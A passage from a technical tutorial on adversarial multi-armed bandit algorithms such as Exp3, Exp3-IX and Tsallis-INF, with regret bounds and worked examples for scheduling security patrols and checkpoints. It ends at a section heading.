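Expected regret doesn't show how much the regret can vary from run to run. With losses and the defender's best learning rate, η = 0.0072, a single loss of 1 in a zone chosen with probability 0.001 divides that zone's weight by about 1,350. The patrol is then unlikely to return for a very long time, even if the zone has become the best one. With rewards and mixing, the danger is instead that the patrol may not visit a good zone in the rounds when it would have earned a reward there. Auer and colleagues estimate in their 2002 paper that the variance of the estimates could raise the regret in one run to the order of T^(3/4).

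Their remedy, Exp3.P, deliberately overestimates the zones it seldom visits. Every round, it adds a bonus proportional to 1/p_t(a) to each zone's estimate, so a neglected zone gains weight until the patrol checks it again. This gives a bound that holds with a chosen probability instead of on average. At 95% probability, the bound is about 6,500 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.65 per round, which is almost no guarantee. Over a million rounds, it falls to 0.07 per round.

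### What no bandit learner can beat

Auer and colleagues also prove that every bandit algorithm has an expected regret of at least (1/20)√(KT) on some sequence, provided T is at least K. They pick one zone at random as the good zone and give it a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε in each round. Every other zone has a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. They set ε to ¼√(K/T), which is just small enough to prevent the learner from finding the good zone. The proof doesn't need an adversary who reacts to the patrol.

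For the defender, ε is 0.0071. If the patrol divides its time evenly, it visits each zone 1,250 times. The good zone then produces about 9 more successes on average than an ordinary one, but the standard deviation of each zone's count is about 18, so random variation can easily mask the difference. A learner can visit one zone more often only by visiting the others less.

The proof compares the rewards the learner sees when zone i is good with those it would see if no zone were good. The two cases differ only in the rounds when the patrol is in zone i, and each of those rounds provides very little evidence, −½ ln(1 − 4ε²) in units of relative entropy. If no zone is good, the average zone gets T/K visits. The evidence from so few visits can raise the average number of visits to the good zone to at most

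T/K + (T/2)√(−(T/K) ln(1 − 4ε²)).

Here that is 1,250 + 2,500 = 3,750 rounds. In the other 6,250 rounds, the patrol gives up 0.0071 per round, so its expected regret is at least 44.

The simplified formula, (1/20)√(KT), gives only 14. Both numbers are below the 71 that a learner who sees everything must already incur against fair coins, so the result adds nothing for 8 zones. It becomes much more useful when the list is long. With 8,000 addresses and 10,000 rounds, every bandit learner has an expected regret of at least 447 on some sequence, while Hedge with full information guarantees at most 212. No bandit algorithm can therefore achieve Hedge's logarithmic dependence on K.

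Bandit algorithms for random rewards often have regret that grows only like ln T. This is consistent with the lower bound because those results fix the gap between the zones and then let T grow, so the learner eventually has enough data to see the gap. In the lower bound, the gap shrinks as T grows.

### Removing the logarithm

Exp3's upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about √(ln K), ignoring constants. Audibert and Bubeck closed this gap in 2009 in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, using a family of algorithms called INF, for "implicitly normalized forecaster". INF chooses each action a with probability ψ(Ĝ(a) − C), where Ĝ(a) is the action's total estimated reward, ψ is an increasing function, and C is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If ψ is an exponential plus a constant, INF is Exp3. If ψ is a suitable power function, the regret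 is at most a constant times √(KT).

This settled how fast the regret must grow, but it did not give the defender a better guarantee. The best constant Audibert and Bubeck mention is 15, which makes the bound 4,240 for 8 zones and 10,000 rounds. Exp3's bound of √(2TK ln K) is smaller for any number of actions a defender could list.

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, brought the constant down to 4 with a member of the same family. It works with estimated losses L̂(a) and chooses zone a with probability

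p_t(a) = 4/(η_t (L̂(a) − x))², with η_t = 2/√t.

The number x again makes the probabilities sum to 1, and can be found with a few steps of Newton's method. Viewed as a follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm, Tsallis-INF replaces Hedge's entropy penalty with one based on the square roots of the probabilities. It doesn't need to know the number of rounds in advance or sometimes choose actions uniformly at random.

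| Algorithm, 8 zones | Bound, 10,000 rounds | Bound, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 with uniform choice (2002) | 1,070 | 10,700 |
| Exp3 on losses, T known | 577 | 5,770 |
| Exp3 on losses, decreasing rate | 816 | 8,160 |
| Tsallis-INF | 1,130 | 11,300 |
| Tsallis-INF, reduced-variance estimates | 1,320 | 6,780 |

The reduced-variance estimates in the last row subtract 1/2 from the observed loss before dividing by the probability, then add it back, except for zones with very small probabilities. Even with these estimates, a defender with 8 zones and 10,000 rounds has no reason to prefer Tsallis-INF, judging by the worst-case bounds. The bound for basic Tsallis-INF is lower than the bound for Exp3 with a decreasing rate only when there are at least 55 actions.

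The main advantage of Tsallis-INF is on random losses. If one zone is always better on average, the regret of Tsallis-INF grows only like ln T, without advance information that the losses are random. For 8 zones with a gap of 0.5 between the best and all the others, the bound is about 730 after 10,000 rounds and 1,010 after a million. Exp3 with a fixed share of uniform choices can't match this, because those choices alone add regret in proportion to T, up to 271 in 10,000 rounds at γ = 0.031.

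The inverse square produces this result because it makes visits to bad zones rarer at the right speed. To keep regret near (ln T)/Δ for a zone that is worse by Δ, a learner should visit that zone in round t with probability about 1/(Δ²t). More visits waste patrols, and fewer leave too high a risk of having picked the wrong zone. By round t the zone's estimated loss exceeds the best zone's by about Δt, and putting Δt and η_t = 2/√t into the formula gives 1/(Δ²t). Suppose zone 2's estimated loss is 2,000 higher than the best zone's after 10,000 rounds, a gap of 0.2 per round. Tsallis-INF still visits zone 2 about once in 440 rounds, whereas Exp3 on losses with a decreasing learning rate visits it about once in 27,000.

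Zimmert and Seldin's experiments agree with the theory. On random losses with means near 0.5, Tsallis-INF with reduced-variance estimates did much better than Exp3 and UCB1, and only slightly worse than Thompson sampling. UCB1 always chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability, given the data, that it is the best. Both assume a fixed random source. In another test, the gaps between the actions stayed fixed while the general level of the losses moved up and down, as it might if intrusions came in waves. The regret of UCB1 and Thompson sampling then grew almost in proportion to T, while that of Tsallis-INF grew like ln T.

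The ln T bound has two limits that matter for security. Its proof requires a single best zone, although experiments suggest that ties don't hurt performance. More importantly, the bounds apply to pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the zone that is best on average over all the random draws, whereas expected regret uses the best zone in each run. The two are equal against an oblivious adversary, whose losses are fixed in advance, but pseudo-regret is a weaker standard against an adversary who adapts. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof by Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang that no algorithm with the best possible pseudo-regret on random data can also have the best possible expected regret against adaptive adversaries.

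### Making each round faster

A straightforward program recomputes all K probabilities in every round. This is fast for 8 zones but slow for a system that makes thousands of decisions per second among a million options. Sato and Ito (2025) observe in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* that Exp3 with a fixed rate changes only one weight per round, so most of this work is unnecessary.

The simpler method stores the weights at the ends of a binary tree, in which every branching point holds the sum of the weights below it. To draw an action, the program picks a random number between 0 and the total weight and uses it to choose a branch at each level. To update, it changes one weight and corrects the sums above it. For 8,000 addresses, drawing and updating take 13 steps each.

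A second method takes constant expected time per round, however many actions there are. It uses the alias method, which stores the probabilities in a table of K equal bins with at most two actions in each. To draw an action, the program picks a bin at random and tosses a weighted coin to choose between its actions. Building the table takes time proportional to K, so Sato and Ito rebuild it only once every K rounds. Between rebuilds the table is out of date, but when Exp3 is run on losses, the weights can only have shrunk since it was built. The program therefore draws an action from the old table, accepts it with probability equal to its current weight divided by its old one, and otherwise draws again. The accepted actions follow the current Exp3 probabilities exactly, so the regret bound does not change. The average number of draws is at most e², or about 7.4, and building the next table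 in the background avoids a pause every K rounds.

The limit of 7.4 assumes that T is at least 2K ln K. In shorter games, Exp3's bound is larger than T, so it guarantees nothing. The threshold is 33 rounds for 8 zones and about 144,000 for 8,000 addresses. A defender with 8,000 addresses and only 10,000 rounds therefore has no useful guarantee from Exp3, however fast the program runs.

A decreasing learning rate changes every weight in every round, which would undo the saving. Sato and Ito therefore lower the rate only once every K rounds. This adds at most K√(ln K) to the regret bound, or about 12 for 8 zones. Their sample programs store raw weights, so a program for real use needs the same protection against underflow as Hedge. *Efficient Online Proportional Sampling with Applications to Smoothed Online Learning* (Mirfakhar, Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2026) gives a related tree structure for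 actions that form a continuous range, such as prices or alarm thresholds. The structure works when some randomness limits how precisely the adversary can place jumps in the rewards.

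## Choosing how much to explore

In the 2002 version of Exp3, the exploration parameter γ sets both the share of uniform choices and the learning rate, γ/K. A larger γ therefore makes the patrol check neglected zones more often and makes the weights respond faster to what it finds.

### Two published rules

In 1995, Auer and colleagues chose a rule for setting γ that minimised the regret bound they could then prove. They replaced it in 2002 when they had a better bound. Both rules use g, an upper limit on the best zone's total reward. A defender who has no tighter limit can use g = T.

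| Version | Rule (at most 1) | γ for 8 zones and 10,000 rounds | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | γ = (K ln K/(2g))^(1/3) | 0.094 | 2,820 |
| 2002 | γ = √(K ln K/((e − 1)g)) | 0.031 | 1,070 |

The 1995 value is three times as large because it minimises a looser bound, not because it is a more cautious choice for harder conditions. A defender who runs the 2002 algorithm should therefore start from the 2002 rule.

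A smaller g gives a larger γ and a smaller bound. Suppose again that one intruder comes each hour for 1,000 hours, a patrol parked in zone 5 would stop 800 of them, and a quiet hour earns a reward of 0. A defender who knew in advance that no zone could earn more than 800 would set γ to 0.11, which gives a bound of 302.

For a defender who has no such limit and doesn't know T, Auer and colleagues offer Exp3.1, which starts with γ = 1 and halves it at each restart. A restart happens when the best zone's estimated total reward outgrows the current guess of g. With 8 zones, γ reaches 1/32, or 0.031, once that total passes about 2,350. The restarts loosen the regret bound, which is about 4,420 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 816 for the loss-based version of Exp3 with a decreasing learning rate.

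### What too little and too much exploration cost

The 2002 bound is (e − 1)γG* + K ln K/γ, where G* is the best zone's total reward. Raising γ increases the first term, because the patrol keeps making uniform choices after it has found the best zone, while lowering γ increases the second, because the weights change slowly. The table's last column gives the approximate regret in an easy case where zone 5 has a reward of 1 in every round and the other zones have none.

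| γ | Lowest possible visit rate for a zone | Bound, 10,000 rounds | Regret in the easy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 round in 8,000 | none | 7,800 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 800 | 1,840 | 1,730 |
| 0.031 | 1 in 258 | 1,070 | 790 |
| 0.094 | 1 in 85 | 1,790 | 980 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 27 | 5,210 | 2,660 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 11 | none | 6,130 |

"None" means that the formula gives a bound above 10,000, which is the most the regret could be anyway. At γ = 0.001, the patrol still goes to zone 5 only a third of the time at the end of the game, although no other zone has ever produced a reward. At γ = 0.7, the weights settle on zone 5 within a hundred rounds, but the patrol still spends 61% of its time elsewhere. A γ of three times the best value, or a third of it, raises the bound by only two thirds.

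### Exploring without uniform choices

The loss-based version of Exp3 does not mix in uniform choices, yet its expected regret is at most √(2TK ln K), which is 577 for the defender. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* credits Gilles Stoltz with pointing out in 2005 that Exp3 does not need uniform mixing.

The bound can be lower still. Neu notes in *Easiness in Bandits* that the same proof gives a bound of √(2S ln K), where S is the sum of the squared losses of all zones over all rounds. S can be as high as KT = 80,000. In the example with 1,000 intruders, it is only 7,000 if a quiet hour counts as a loss of 0, because each intruder then causes a loss of 1 in seven zones. A defender who knew this limit in advance would set η to 0.024 and have a bound of 171.

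The bounds are for regret averaged over many runs, but the defender has only one run, so uniform choices may not be a waste of patrols even though they look wasteful on these figures.

### How a single run can go wrong

*On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Pogodin and Lattimore, 2019) proves that Exp3 without uniform exploration can have a regret of at least T/4 with a probability that does not shrink as T grows. The variance of its regret is then of order T², the largest possible order for losses between 0 and 1.

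| | Loss per round, first 5,000 rounds | Loss per round, last 5,000 rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone A | 0.5 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Zone B | 0 | 1 | 5,000 |

(In the proof, zone A's early loss is a number tuned to T, at most 0.5.)

In the first half, the learner correctly moves towards zone B. Each visit to zone A raises A's estimated total loss by 0.5 divided by A's current probability. With the usual learning rate for two zones, 0.0083, the estimate is 820 after 169 visits, and A's probability is 1 in 923. The next visit adds 461 to the estimate and cuts the probability to about 1 in 43,000.

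In most runs the patrol doesn't visit A again before round 5,000, when zone B starts to lose. B's estimated total overtakes A's about 1,280 rounds later, and the patrol moves to A. It finishes with a total loss about 1,100 lower than A's, so its regret is negative. In about one run in 18, the patrol by chance makes one more visit to A in the first half. This visit adds about 21,500 to A's estimated total, although A's true total is only 2,500. B's estimated total cannot catch up in the remaining 5,000 rounds, so the patrol stays in B, loses every round, and ends with a regret of about 2,600. Expected regret doesn't reveal this problem because the average over all runs is well below zero.

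Uniform choices prevent this failure. With two zones and γ = 0.031, no probability falls below 0.0155, so a loss of 0.5 never produces an estimate above about 32. Switching to another algorithm that makes no uniform choices may not help. Pogodin and Lattimore show that a fixed-rate relative of Tsallis-INF, with the same square-root penalty, also has a variance of order T². They suspect that a penalty based on logarithms of the probabilities would be more stable.

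### Exp3.P and Exp3-IX

Exp3.P keeps the uniform choices and adds a bonus to every estimate, equal to a constant b divided by the zone's probability. For 95% confidence, the settings of Auer and colleagues give the defender γ = 0.063 and b = 0.027. A zone that gets half the patrols then receives a bonus of 0.05 per round, while a zone at the minimum probability, 1 in 127, receives 3.4, which is more than any real reward. With probability at least 95%, these bonuses and a fixed starting allowance keep the estimated total at or above the true total for all eight zones at once, so a few unlucky draws cannot keep a good zone's estimate too low.

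The drawback is the uniform choices, which alone can cost the defender 553 in 10,000 rounds. Researchers widely believed that a guarantee for single runs required them. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, proved otherwise with Exp3-IX, where IX stands for "implicit exploration". It is the loss-based version of Exp3 with one change, a small constant c in the denominator of the estimate:

estimated loss = observed loss / (p_t(a) + c), with c = η/2.

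(Neu's symbol for c is also γ, although c is not a share of random choices.)

For the defender, η is 0.0072 and c is 0.0036. If the patrol takes a loss of 1 in a zone it had a 0.001 probability of choosing, the Exp3-IX estimate is 217, compared with 1,000 without c. The loss then divides the zone's weight by less than 5 instead of about 1,350. No estimate exceeds 1/c, and η/c = 2, so no single loss can divide a weight by more than e², or about 7.4.

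The estimates are now too low on average. The average estimate is 97% of the true loss for a zone with a probability of 1/8, but only 22% for a zone with a probability of 0.001. Neglected zones therefore look better than they are, and the patrol returns to them sooner. To prove that the estimates never run far above the true losses, let ℓ be a zone's true loss and p its probability.

1. When the patrol visits the zone, the estimate is at most ln(1 + 2cℓ/p)/(2c).
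2. The mean of exp(2c × estimate) is therefore at most 1 + 2cℓ, which is at most exp(2cℓ).
3. Over all rounds, exp(2c × (estimated total − true total)) has a mean of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds K/δ with a probability of at most δ/K.
4. Adding up the K zones, the chance that any estimated total exceeds the true one by more than ln(K/δ)/(2c) is at most δ.

With δ = 0.05, that margin is 704 for the defender. In the two-zone example, the ordinary estimate overshot by about 20,000.

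With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Exp3-IX is at most

2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ).

This table compares the guarantees at 95% probability. The newer Exp3.P settings come from the survey that credits Stoltz.

| Algorithm, 8 zones | Uniform choices in 10,000 rounds | Bound, 10,000 rounds | Bound, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3.P, 2002 settings | 6.3% | 6,500 | 70,400 |
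| Exp3.P, newer settings | 4.3% | 2,690 | 26,900 |
| Exp3-IX, T known | 0 | 2,180 | 21,800 |
| Exp3-IX, decreasing rate | 0 | 3,080 | 30,800 |

The settings in the last three rows do not depend on δ, so a single run has a guarantee at every confidence level. A defender who cares only about the 95% level can tune Exp3-IX for it, which lowers the regret bound over 10,000 rounds to about 1,800. These bounds also help against an attacker who reacts to the patrol, since Exp3's bound on expected regret holds only when the adversary fixes the losses in advance. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* averages the Exp3.P guarantee over all confidence levels and gets an expected regret of at most 2,300 against either kind of adversary.

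Neu also compared Exp3, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX on a problem with 10 actions and a million rounds. Eight actions had a mean loss of 0.5, and the ninth had 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, so a learner that had stopped choosing it would miss the change. Neu multiplied each algorithm's theoretical parameters by factors from 0.01 to 100 and ran each setting 50 times. Exp3-IX did much better than Exp3.P, and it was less sensitive than plain Exp3 to the choice of parameters after the losses shifted. In several experiments, the algorithms with the added constant still tried every action roughly √T times, although they were not required to. For the defender, that would be about 100 visits per zone. It was an open question whether a learner needs that many visits for a near-optimal guarantee.

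### Learning when a language model should not answer

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses Exp3-IX to decide when a language model should reply "I don't know". In each round, the learner's action is to draw one of 1,000 confidence thresholds, and the model answers only if its confidence score reaches that threshold. The user then marks the answer as right or wrong but never supplies the correct one. The loss penalizes abstaining, but penalizes errors much more. The goal is to keep the proportion of the model's answers that are wrong below a chosen target.

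Plain Exp3-IX learns slowly with so many actions. For 30,000 questions, its regret bound is over 40,000, which guarantees nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore use each result to work out the loss of many thresholds. If the model answers and is wrong, every threshold low enough to let that answer through would have led to the same error. If it abstains, every threshold too high for that answer would also have made it abstain. Their version updates all these thresholds together, dividing each loss by their total probability plus the constant. This removes the factor of √1,000 from the growth of the regret and lowers the bound that holds with 95% probability to about 2,070.

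In a test with GPT-5.4 on trivia questions, with a target error rate of 5%, the extended version of Exp3-IX stayed much closer to the target than the plain version. When the questions suddenly switched to a harder set, the plain version's error rate jumped, while the extended version kept its error rate under control. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 rounds with a target of 10%, the extended version had an error rate of about 11%, compared with 19% for a model that always answered. It missed the target by more when 80% of the questions came from the harder set, with an error rate of 13.8% against a target of 10%.

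Alarm thresholds are similar, because what an analyst finds by investigating an alert applies to every threshold that would have raised it. A patrol also learns more if it can see into other zones. Suppose the 8 zones form a ring and the patrol sees what happens in its own zone and the two next to it. Any set of zones with no two adjacent then has at most 4 members, so the unavoidable regret grows with √4 instead of √8, apart from logarithmic factors.

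### A simulated border patrol

*Online Learning Methods for Border Patrol Resource Allocation* (Klíma, Kiekintveld and Lisý, 2014) simulates a problem very close to the running example. A border has 8 zones and one patrol. In each of 10,000 rounds, 10 attackers try to cross, each picking a zone independently from the same distribution. The patrol catches everyone who picks its zone and does not see the others. The score is the share of attackers caught, averaged over 50 runs. A patrol that chooses its zone uniformly at random catches 12.5%.

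There are four types of attacker:

- The fixed random attacker draws a distribution over the zones at the start and keeps it.
- The changing random attacker draws a new distribution every 2,000 rounds.
- The adaptive attacker knows how often the patrol has visited each zone. It values a zone at a base amount minus the penalty for capture times the zone's share of past patrols. In every round, it moves half of its probability to the zone with the highest value.
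- The adaptive attacker with changes does the same, but its base amounts change every 2,000 rounds.

Klíma and colleagues first ran Exp3 with five values of γ.

| Attacker | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random | 20.05% | 19.47% | 16.77% | 15.13% | 12.53% |
| Changing random | 15.33% | 15.11% | 14.54% | 13.74% | 12.51% |
| Adaptive | 14.65% | 15.18% | 16.06% | 16.58% | 12.50% |
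| Adaptive with changes | 15.03% | 15.84% | 16.69% | 15.90% | 12.52% |

A run has 100,000 attempted crossings, so one percentage point is 1,000 people. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 catches 1,930 more adaptive attackers but 4,920 fewer fixed ones. Against both random attackers, the lowest γ tested worked best, so an even lower value, such as 0.031, might have worked better.

They then compared Exp3 with two versions of UCB, the rule based on optimistic estimates. Sliding-window UCB uses only the most recent rounds, and a constant B sets the size of the bonus for zones it has rarely visited in that window. Its results depend on its settings even more than Exp3's do.

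| Sliding-window UCB | Fixed random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| B = 1, window of 1,000 rounds | 23.08% | 15.90% |
| B = 0.5, window of 5,000 rounds | 21.43% | 12.68% |
| B = 20, window of 5,000 rounds | 16.28% | 28.98% |

For the main comparison, Klíma and colleagues used the settings that worked best against the adaptive attacker, which were γ = 0.7 for Exp3 and B = 20 with a window of 5,000 rounds for sliding-window UCB. Ordinary UCB learned fastest and caught the most against the fixed random attacker. When the random attacker changed its distribution, every learner's catch rate dropped sharply and then recovered, and sliding-window UCB was steadier than ordinary UCB. Sliding-window UCB caught the most against both adaptive attackers, though its catch rate declined over time. Exp3 came second against the adaptive attacker without changes and was fairly stable. It did poorly against the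 fixed attacker partly because of its setting, since γ = 0.1 would have caught about a third more.

The 28.98% is probably specific to this attacker. The attackers gather in zones that the patrol has visited less than the zones' value justifies. A large B also sends the patrol to zones it has visited little, so it tends to meet the attackers there. UCB is random only when it breaks ties, so an attacker who knew the rule and could reconstruct the patrol's observations could predict the next zone and avoid it. None of the four simulated attackers tries this.

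### Why 0.7 is so far from 0.031

The study does not explain why the best γ against the adaptive attacker is more than twenty times the theoretical value. One possible explanation is that uniform choices deter attackers as well as collect information. The 2002 bound takes the sequence of rewards as given and compares the patrol with the best fixed zone on that sequence, so it does not measure deterrence. The simulated attacker, however, responds to patrol frequencies, so uniform choices change where the attackers go. With γ = 0.1, a neglected zone may get as little as 1.25% of the patrols, and attackers can cross there almost freely, whereas with γ = 0.7 every zone gets at least 8.75%, so no crossing point is nearly safe for them.

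The table is equally consistent with the patrol gaining more from reacting quickly than from spreading out. The study cites the 2002 algorithm, in which a higher γ also means a higher learning rate. At γ = 0.7, the weights respond seven times as strongly to each estimated reward as at γ = 0.1. Reacting quickly may help against this attacker, which can move 97% of its probability to a new zone in five rounds. Varying γ and the learning rate separately would show which effect matters more.

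Either way, 0.7 is not a general recommendation for adaptive opponents, because the regret guarantee does not hold at that value and the study tested it against only one way of adapting.

### Setting γ and testing the choice

1. Start from the theory. If outcomes come as losses, use Exp3-IX with η = √(2 ln K/(KT)), c = η/2 and no uniform choices. If they come as rewards, use the 2002 rule with the smallest g that the evidence supports.
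2. Add a minimum visit rate if the site needs one, for deterrence or to make the records easier to audit. Visiting every zone at least once a week on average requires γ/K to be at least 1/168, so γ = 0.048 for 8 zones. In 10,000 rounds this costs at most 417.
3. Simulate several attackers, including one that never changes, one that changes suddenly and one that responds to patrol frequencies.
4. Try values of γ that differ by factors of about three, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. If the best one is at the end of the range, extend the range.
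5. Vary the learning rate separately. With losses, any combination is possible. With rewards, keep the rate at or below γ/K, because the proof needs every exponent to be at most 1.
6. Run each setting at least 300 times, and record the worst 5% of runs as well as the average. A failure that happens in 1% of runs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs, but only a 39% chance in 50.
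7. For each attacker, subtract each setting's result from the best result any setting achieved. Choose the setting whose largest shortfall is smallest.

For the border-patrol table, the last step gives γ = 0.3. Its largest shortfall is 1.40 percentage points, against the adaptive attacker, compared with largest shortfalls of 1.93 points for γ = 0.1 and 4.92 for γ = 0.7. The defender's regret bound at γ = 0.3 is 5,210, about five times the bound at γ = 0.031, so this choice makes sense only if the real attackers resemble the simulated ones.

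## Fitting the method to a security problem

Before running Hedge or Exp3, a defender has to decide what counts as an action, what the learner will see after each round, and whether the attacker knows the patrol probabilities before picking a target. With 8 zones and one patrol, the defender can simply treat each zone as an action. With several patrols, the number of possible placements grows so quickly that treating each one as an action becomes impractical.

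### When there are too many actions

Suppose the defender has 5 teams for 20 targets, which might be buildings or parts of a computer network. The attacker attacks one target each round, and the reward is 1 if a team is there and 0 if not. If every way of placing the teams is an action, K is 15,504.

With full information, Hedge handles this easily. Its regret bound over 10,000 rounds is about 220, compared with 102 for 8 actions. Under bandit feedback, the bound for loss-based Exp3 is about 54,700, which is more than the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. The bound falls below the number of rounds only after about 299,000 rounds, or 34 years of hourly patrols.

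Exp3 does so badly because it treats the placements as unrelated. When the team at target 7 stops an attack, any of the 3,876 placements that include target 7 would have stopped it, but Exp3 credits only the one the defender used. A better learner keeps a separate record for each target. This requires semi-bandit feedback, where the defender sees a separate result for each target it covered and nothing about the others. The defender gets this feedback if each of its five teams files a report, but not if it learns only the day's total losses.

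The payoffs must also add up across targets. Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2016), in *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge*, show that they do in a standard security game. Suppose an attack on target 7 costs £600 if no team is there and brings a gain of £200 if one is, so a team there is worth £800. The defender's payoff in a round is the payoff with no teams anywhere, plus the worth of each team at an attacked target. The first part does not depend on where the teams went, so the learner can ignore it. The learner then has only 20 rewards to estimate in each round, instead of 15,504.

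### Exponential weights for several teams

*Combining online learning and equilibrium computation in security games* (Klíma, Lisý and Kiekintveld, 2015) uses COMB-EXP-1, a version of Exp3 that stores the probability of covering each target. With 5 teams and 20 targets, the probabilities add up to 5, and each starts at 0.25.

1. Draw five targets in such a way that each target's chance of selection equals its stored probability.
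2. For each covered target, divide the observed loss by the target's probability. The other 15 targets get an estimate of 0.
3. Multiply each probability by exp(−η × estimated loss).
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 5 again and none exceeds 1.

For step 1, lay the 20 probabilities end to end on a line of length 5 and draw a random number y between 0 and 1. Then cover the targets whose stretches of the line contain y, y + 1, y + 2, y + 3 and y + 4. No stretch is longer than 1, so these are always five different targets.

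This draw gives every target the right probability, but it produces few different placements. At the start, when every stretch is 0.25 long, only four placements are possible, and target 1 is always covered together with targets 5, 9, 13 and 17. An attacker who saw a team at target 1 would know where the other four teams were. Shuffling the order of the targets before each draw removes the pattern and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

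The relative-entropy correction that Hedge uses for restricted schedules does step 4 exactly. As a shortcut, Klíma and colleagues reduce every probability above 1 to 1 and scale the rest to restore the total. The scaling can push another probability above 1, so one pass is not always enough, but repeating both steps until none exceeds 1 gives the exact answer.

With exact rescaling, the regret proof for loss-based Exp3 still holds. The bound for d teams and n targets is √(2dnT ln(n/d)), which equals Exp3's bound when there is one team. With 5 teams and 20 targets, the bound over 10,000 rounds is 1,665, or about one attack in six. This guarantee is weak, but plain Exp3 has none here.

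### Follow the perturbed leader

Exponential weights are harder to use when the teams' movements are restricted. If one team can reach only the northern targets and another must return to base every second hour, the permitted placements may be hard to describe, and steps 1 and 4 may have no simple solution. Follow the perturbed leader requires only a program that finds the best permitted placement for a given list of target values. In each round, it adds random noise to every target's estimated total reward and chooses the permitted placement with the highest noisy total. Without restrictions, that means covering the five targets with the highest noisy totals. Like Hedge's random draw, the noise ensures that a target with a slightly lower estimated total still gets a team fairly often.

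Xu and colleagues call their version FPL-UE, for "follow the perturbed leader with uniform exploration". It has to divide each observed reward by the probability of covering the target, but there is no convenient formula for that probability. The program therefore repeats the selection with fresh noise until the target appears, and counts the attempts. If the probability is 0.2, the count averages 5, which is 1/0.2, so the program can multiply the reward by the count instead of dividing by the probability. It makes at most M attempts, so it doesn't run indefinitely when a target is rarely selected.

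Gergely Neu and Gábor Bartók had developed this counting method for losses. With rewards, a learner can neglect a good target for too long, as Exp3 can without mixing. FPL-UE therefore also makes a share γ of its choices at random from a list of placements that together include every target. With m attacks per round, the stated regret bound is

γmT + 2Td exp(−Mγ/n) + d(ln n + 1)/η + ηmT min(m, d),

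where 1/η is the average size of the noise. For 5 teams, 20 targets and one attack per round, the recommended settings are a γ of 0.022, an η of 0.045 and an M of about 9,700. The bound is then about 1,120.

However, one step in the printed proof assumes that the estimated rewards in a round add up to at most m, which is true only of the real rewards. For example, if a team stops an attack at a target it covers once in 100 rounds, the estimated reward is about 100. Because of this gap, the figure of 1,120 is not yet a guarantee.

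| Method, 5 teams and 20 targets | What the defender must see | Regret bound, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge on all placements | The result at every target | 220 |
| Exponential weights by target | The result at each covered target | 1,665 |
| FPL-UE | The result at each covered target | 1,120, with a gap in the proof |
| Exp3 on all placements | Only the total | None |

Xu and colleagues also compare FPL-UE with a defender who knows every attack in advance. When placement is unrestricted, FPL-UE earns at least d/n of that defender's reward, here a quarter, minus a term that grows like √T. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since placing the five teams uniformly at random also earns a quarter on average.

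In simulation, FPL-UE did better than its theory suggests. The test had 100 targets, 10 patrols and 1,000 rounds, with 1, 5 or 15 attacks per round. The five types of attacker ranged from one who chose targets at random to one who chose the best targets given past patrol frequencies. FPL-UE settled against all five, but Neu and Bartók's version, which has no uniform choices, failed to settle within 1,000 rounds against the attacker who used patrol frequencies and the one who hit the same targets every time.

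The other competitor was a model of human attackers that used the attackers' payoffs and a record of every past attack, neither of which FPL-UE had. This model did slightly better than FPL-UE against two of the five attacker types and had no clear advantage against the others. Each published curve comes from one randomly generated game, although the general trend was similar in the other games.

### Checkpoints that share a route

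Two teams' payoffs can't simply be added together when both teams can stop the same intruder. If each of two checkpoints on a road stops half the smugglers who reach it, together they stop 75%, not 100%. Treating each checkpoint as a separate target would overvalue the second one.

Guo, An and Tran-Thanh (2017), in *Playing Repeated Network Interdiction Games with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, solve this by estimating the traffic on each route instead of the value of each checkpoint. The defender knows the possible routes and the share of passing traffic that each checkpoint stops, but not the traffic flow on each route. Any set of checkpoints stops a known proportion of the traffic on each route, so its payoff is a weighted sum of the unknown flows. The amount caught at a single checkpoint is also such a sum. With 20 routes, 20 suitable readings give 20 equations that can be solved for all the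 flows.

The algorithm, SBGA, uses a share γ of its rounds for test placements that provide these equations. With 10 teams and 20 routes it needs two such placements, and each test round uses one of them at random. SBGA doubles the readings because each test round uses only one of the two placements, and divides them by γ because only that share of rounds are tests. This makes the estimated flows right on average. In all other rounds, SBGA follows the perturbed leader on the estimated flows.

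The regret is of order T^(2/3), even against an attacker who reacts to past placements. When one placement gives enough readings for all the routes, the bound is 5√m · T^(2/3), where m is now the number of routes. For 20 routes and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 10,379, slightly more than the largest possible regret.

The simulation results were far better. Guo and colleagues generated a random road network with 200 junctions, 100 checkpoints and 20 smuggling routes, and gave the defender 10 or 20 teams. After about 50 of the 1,000 rounds, SBGA's average regret per round was below 20% of what the best fixed placement earned. SBGA kept its advantage over two older algorithms even when the defender's estimates of how much each checkpoint stops were wrong by up to 30%. FPL-UE was too slow to run on this network, and on a smaller one with 20 checkpoints and 5 teams it had clearly higher regret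 than SBGA.

### When the attacker studies the schedule first

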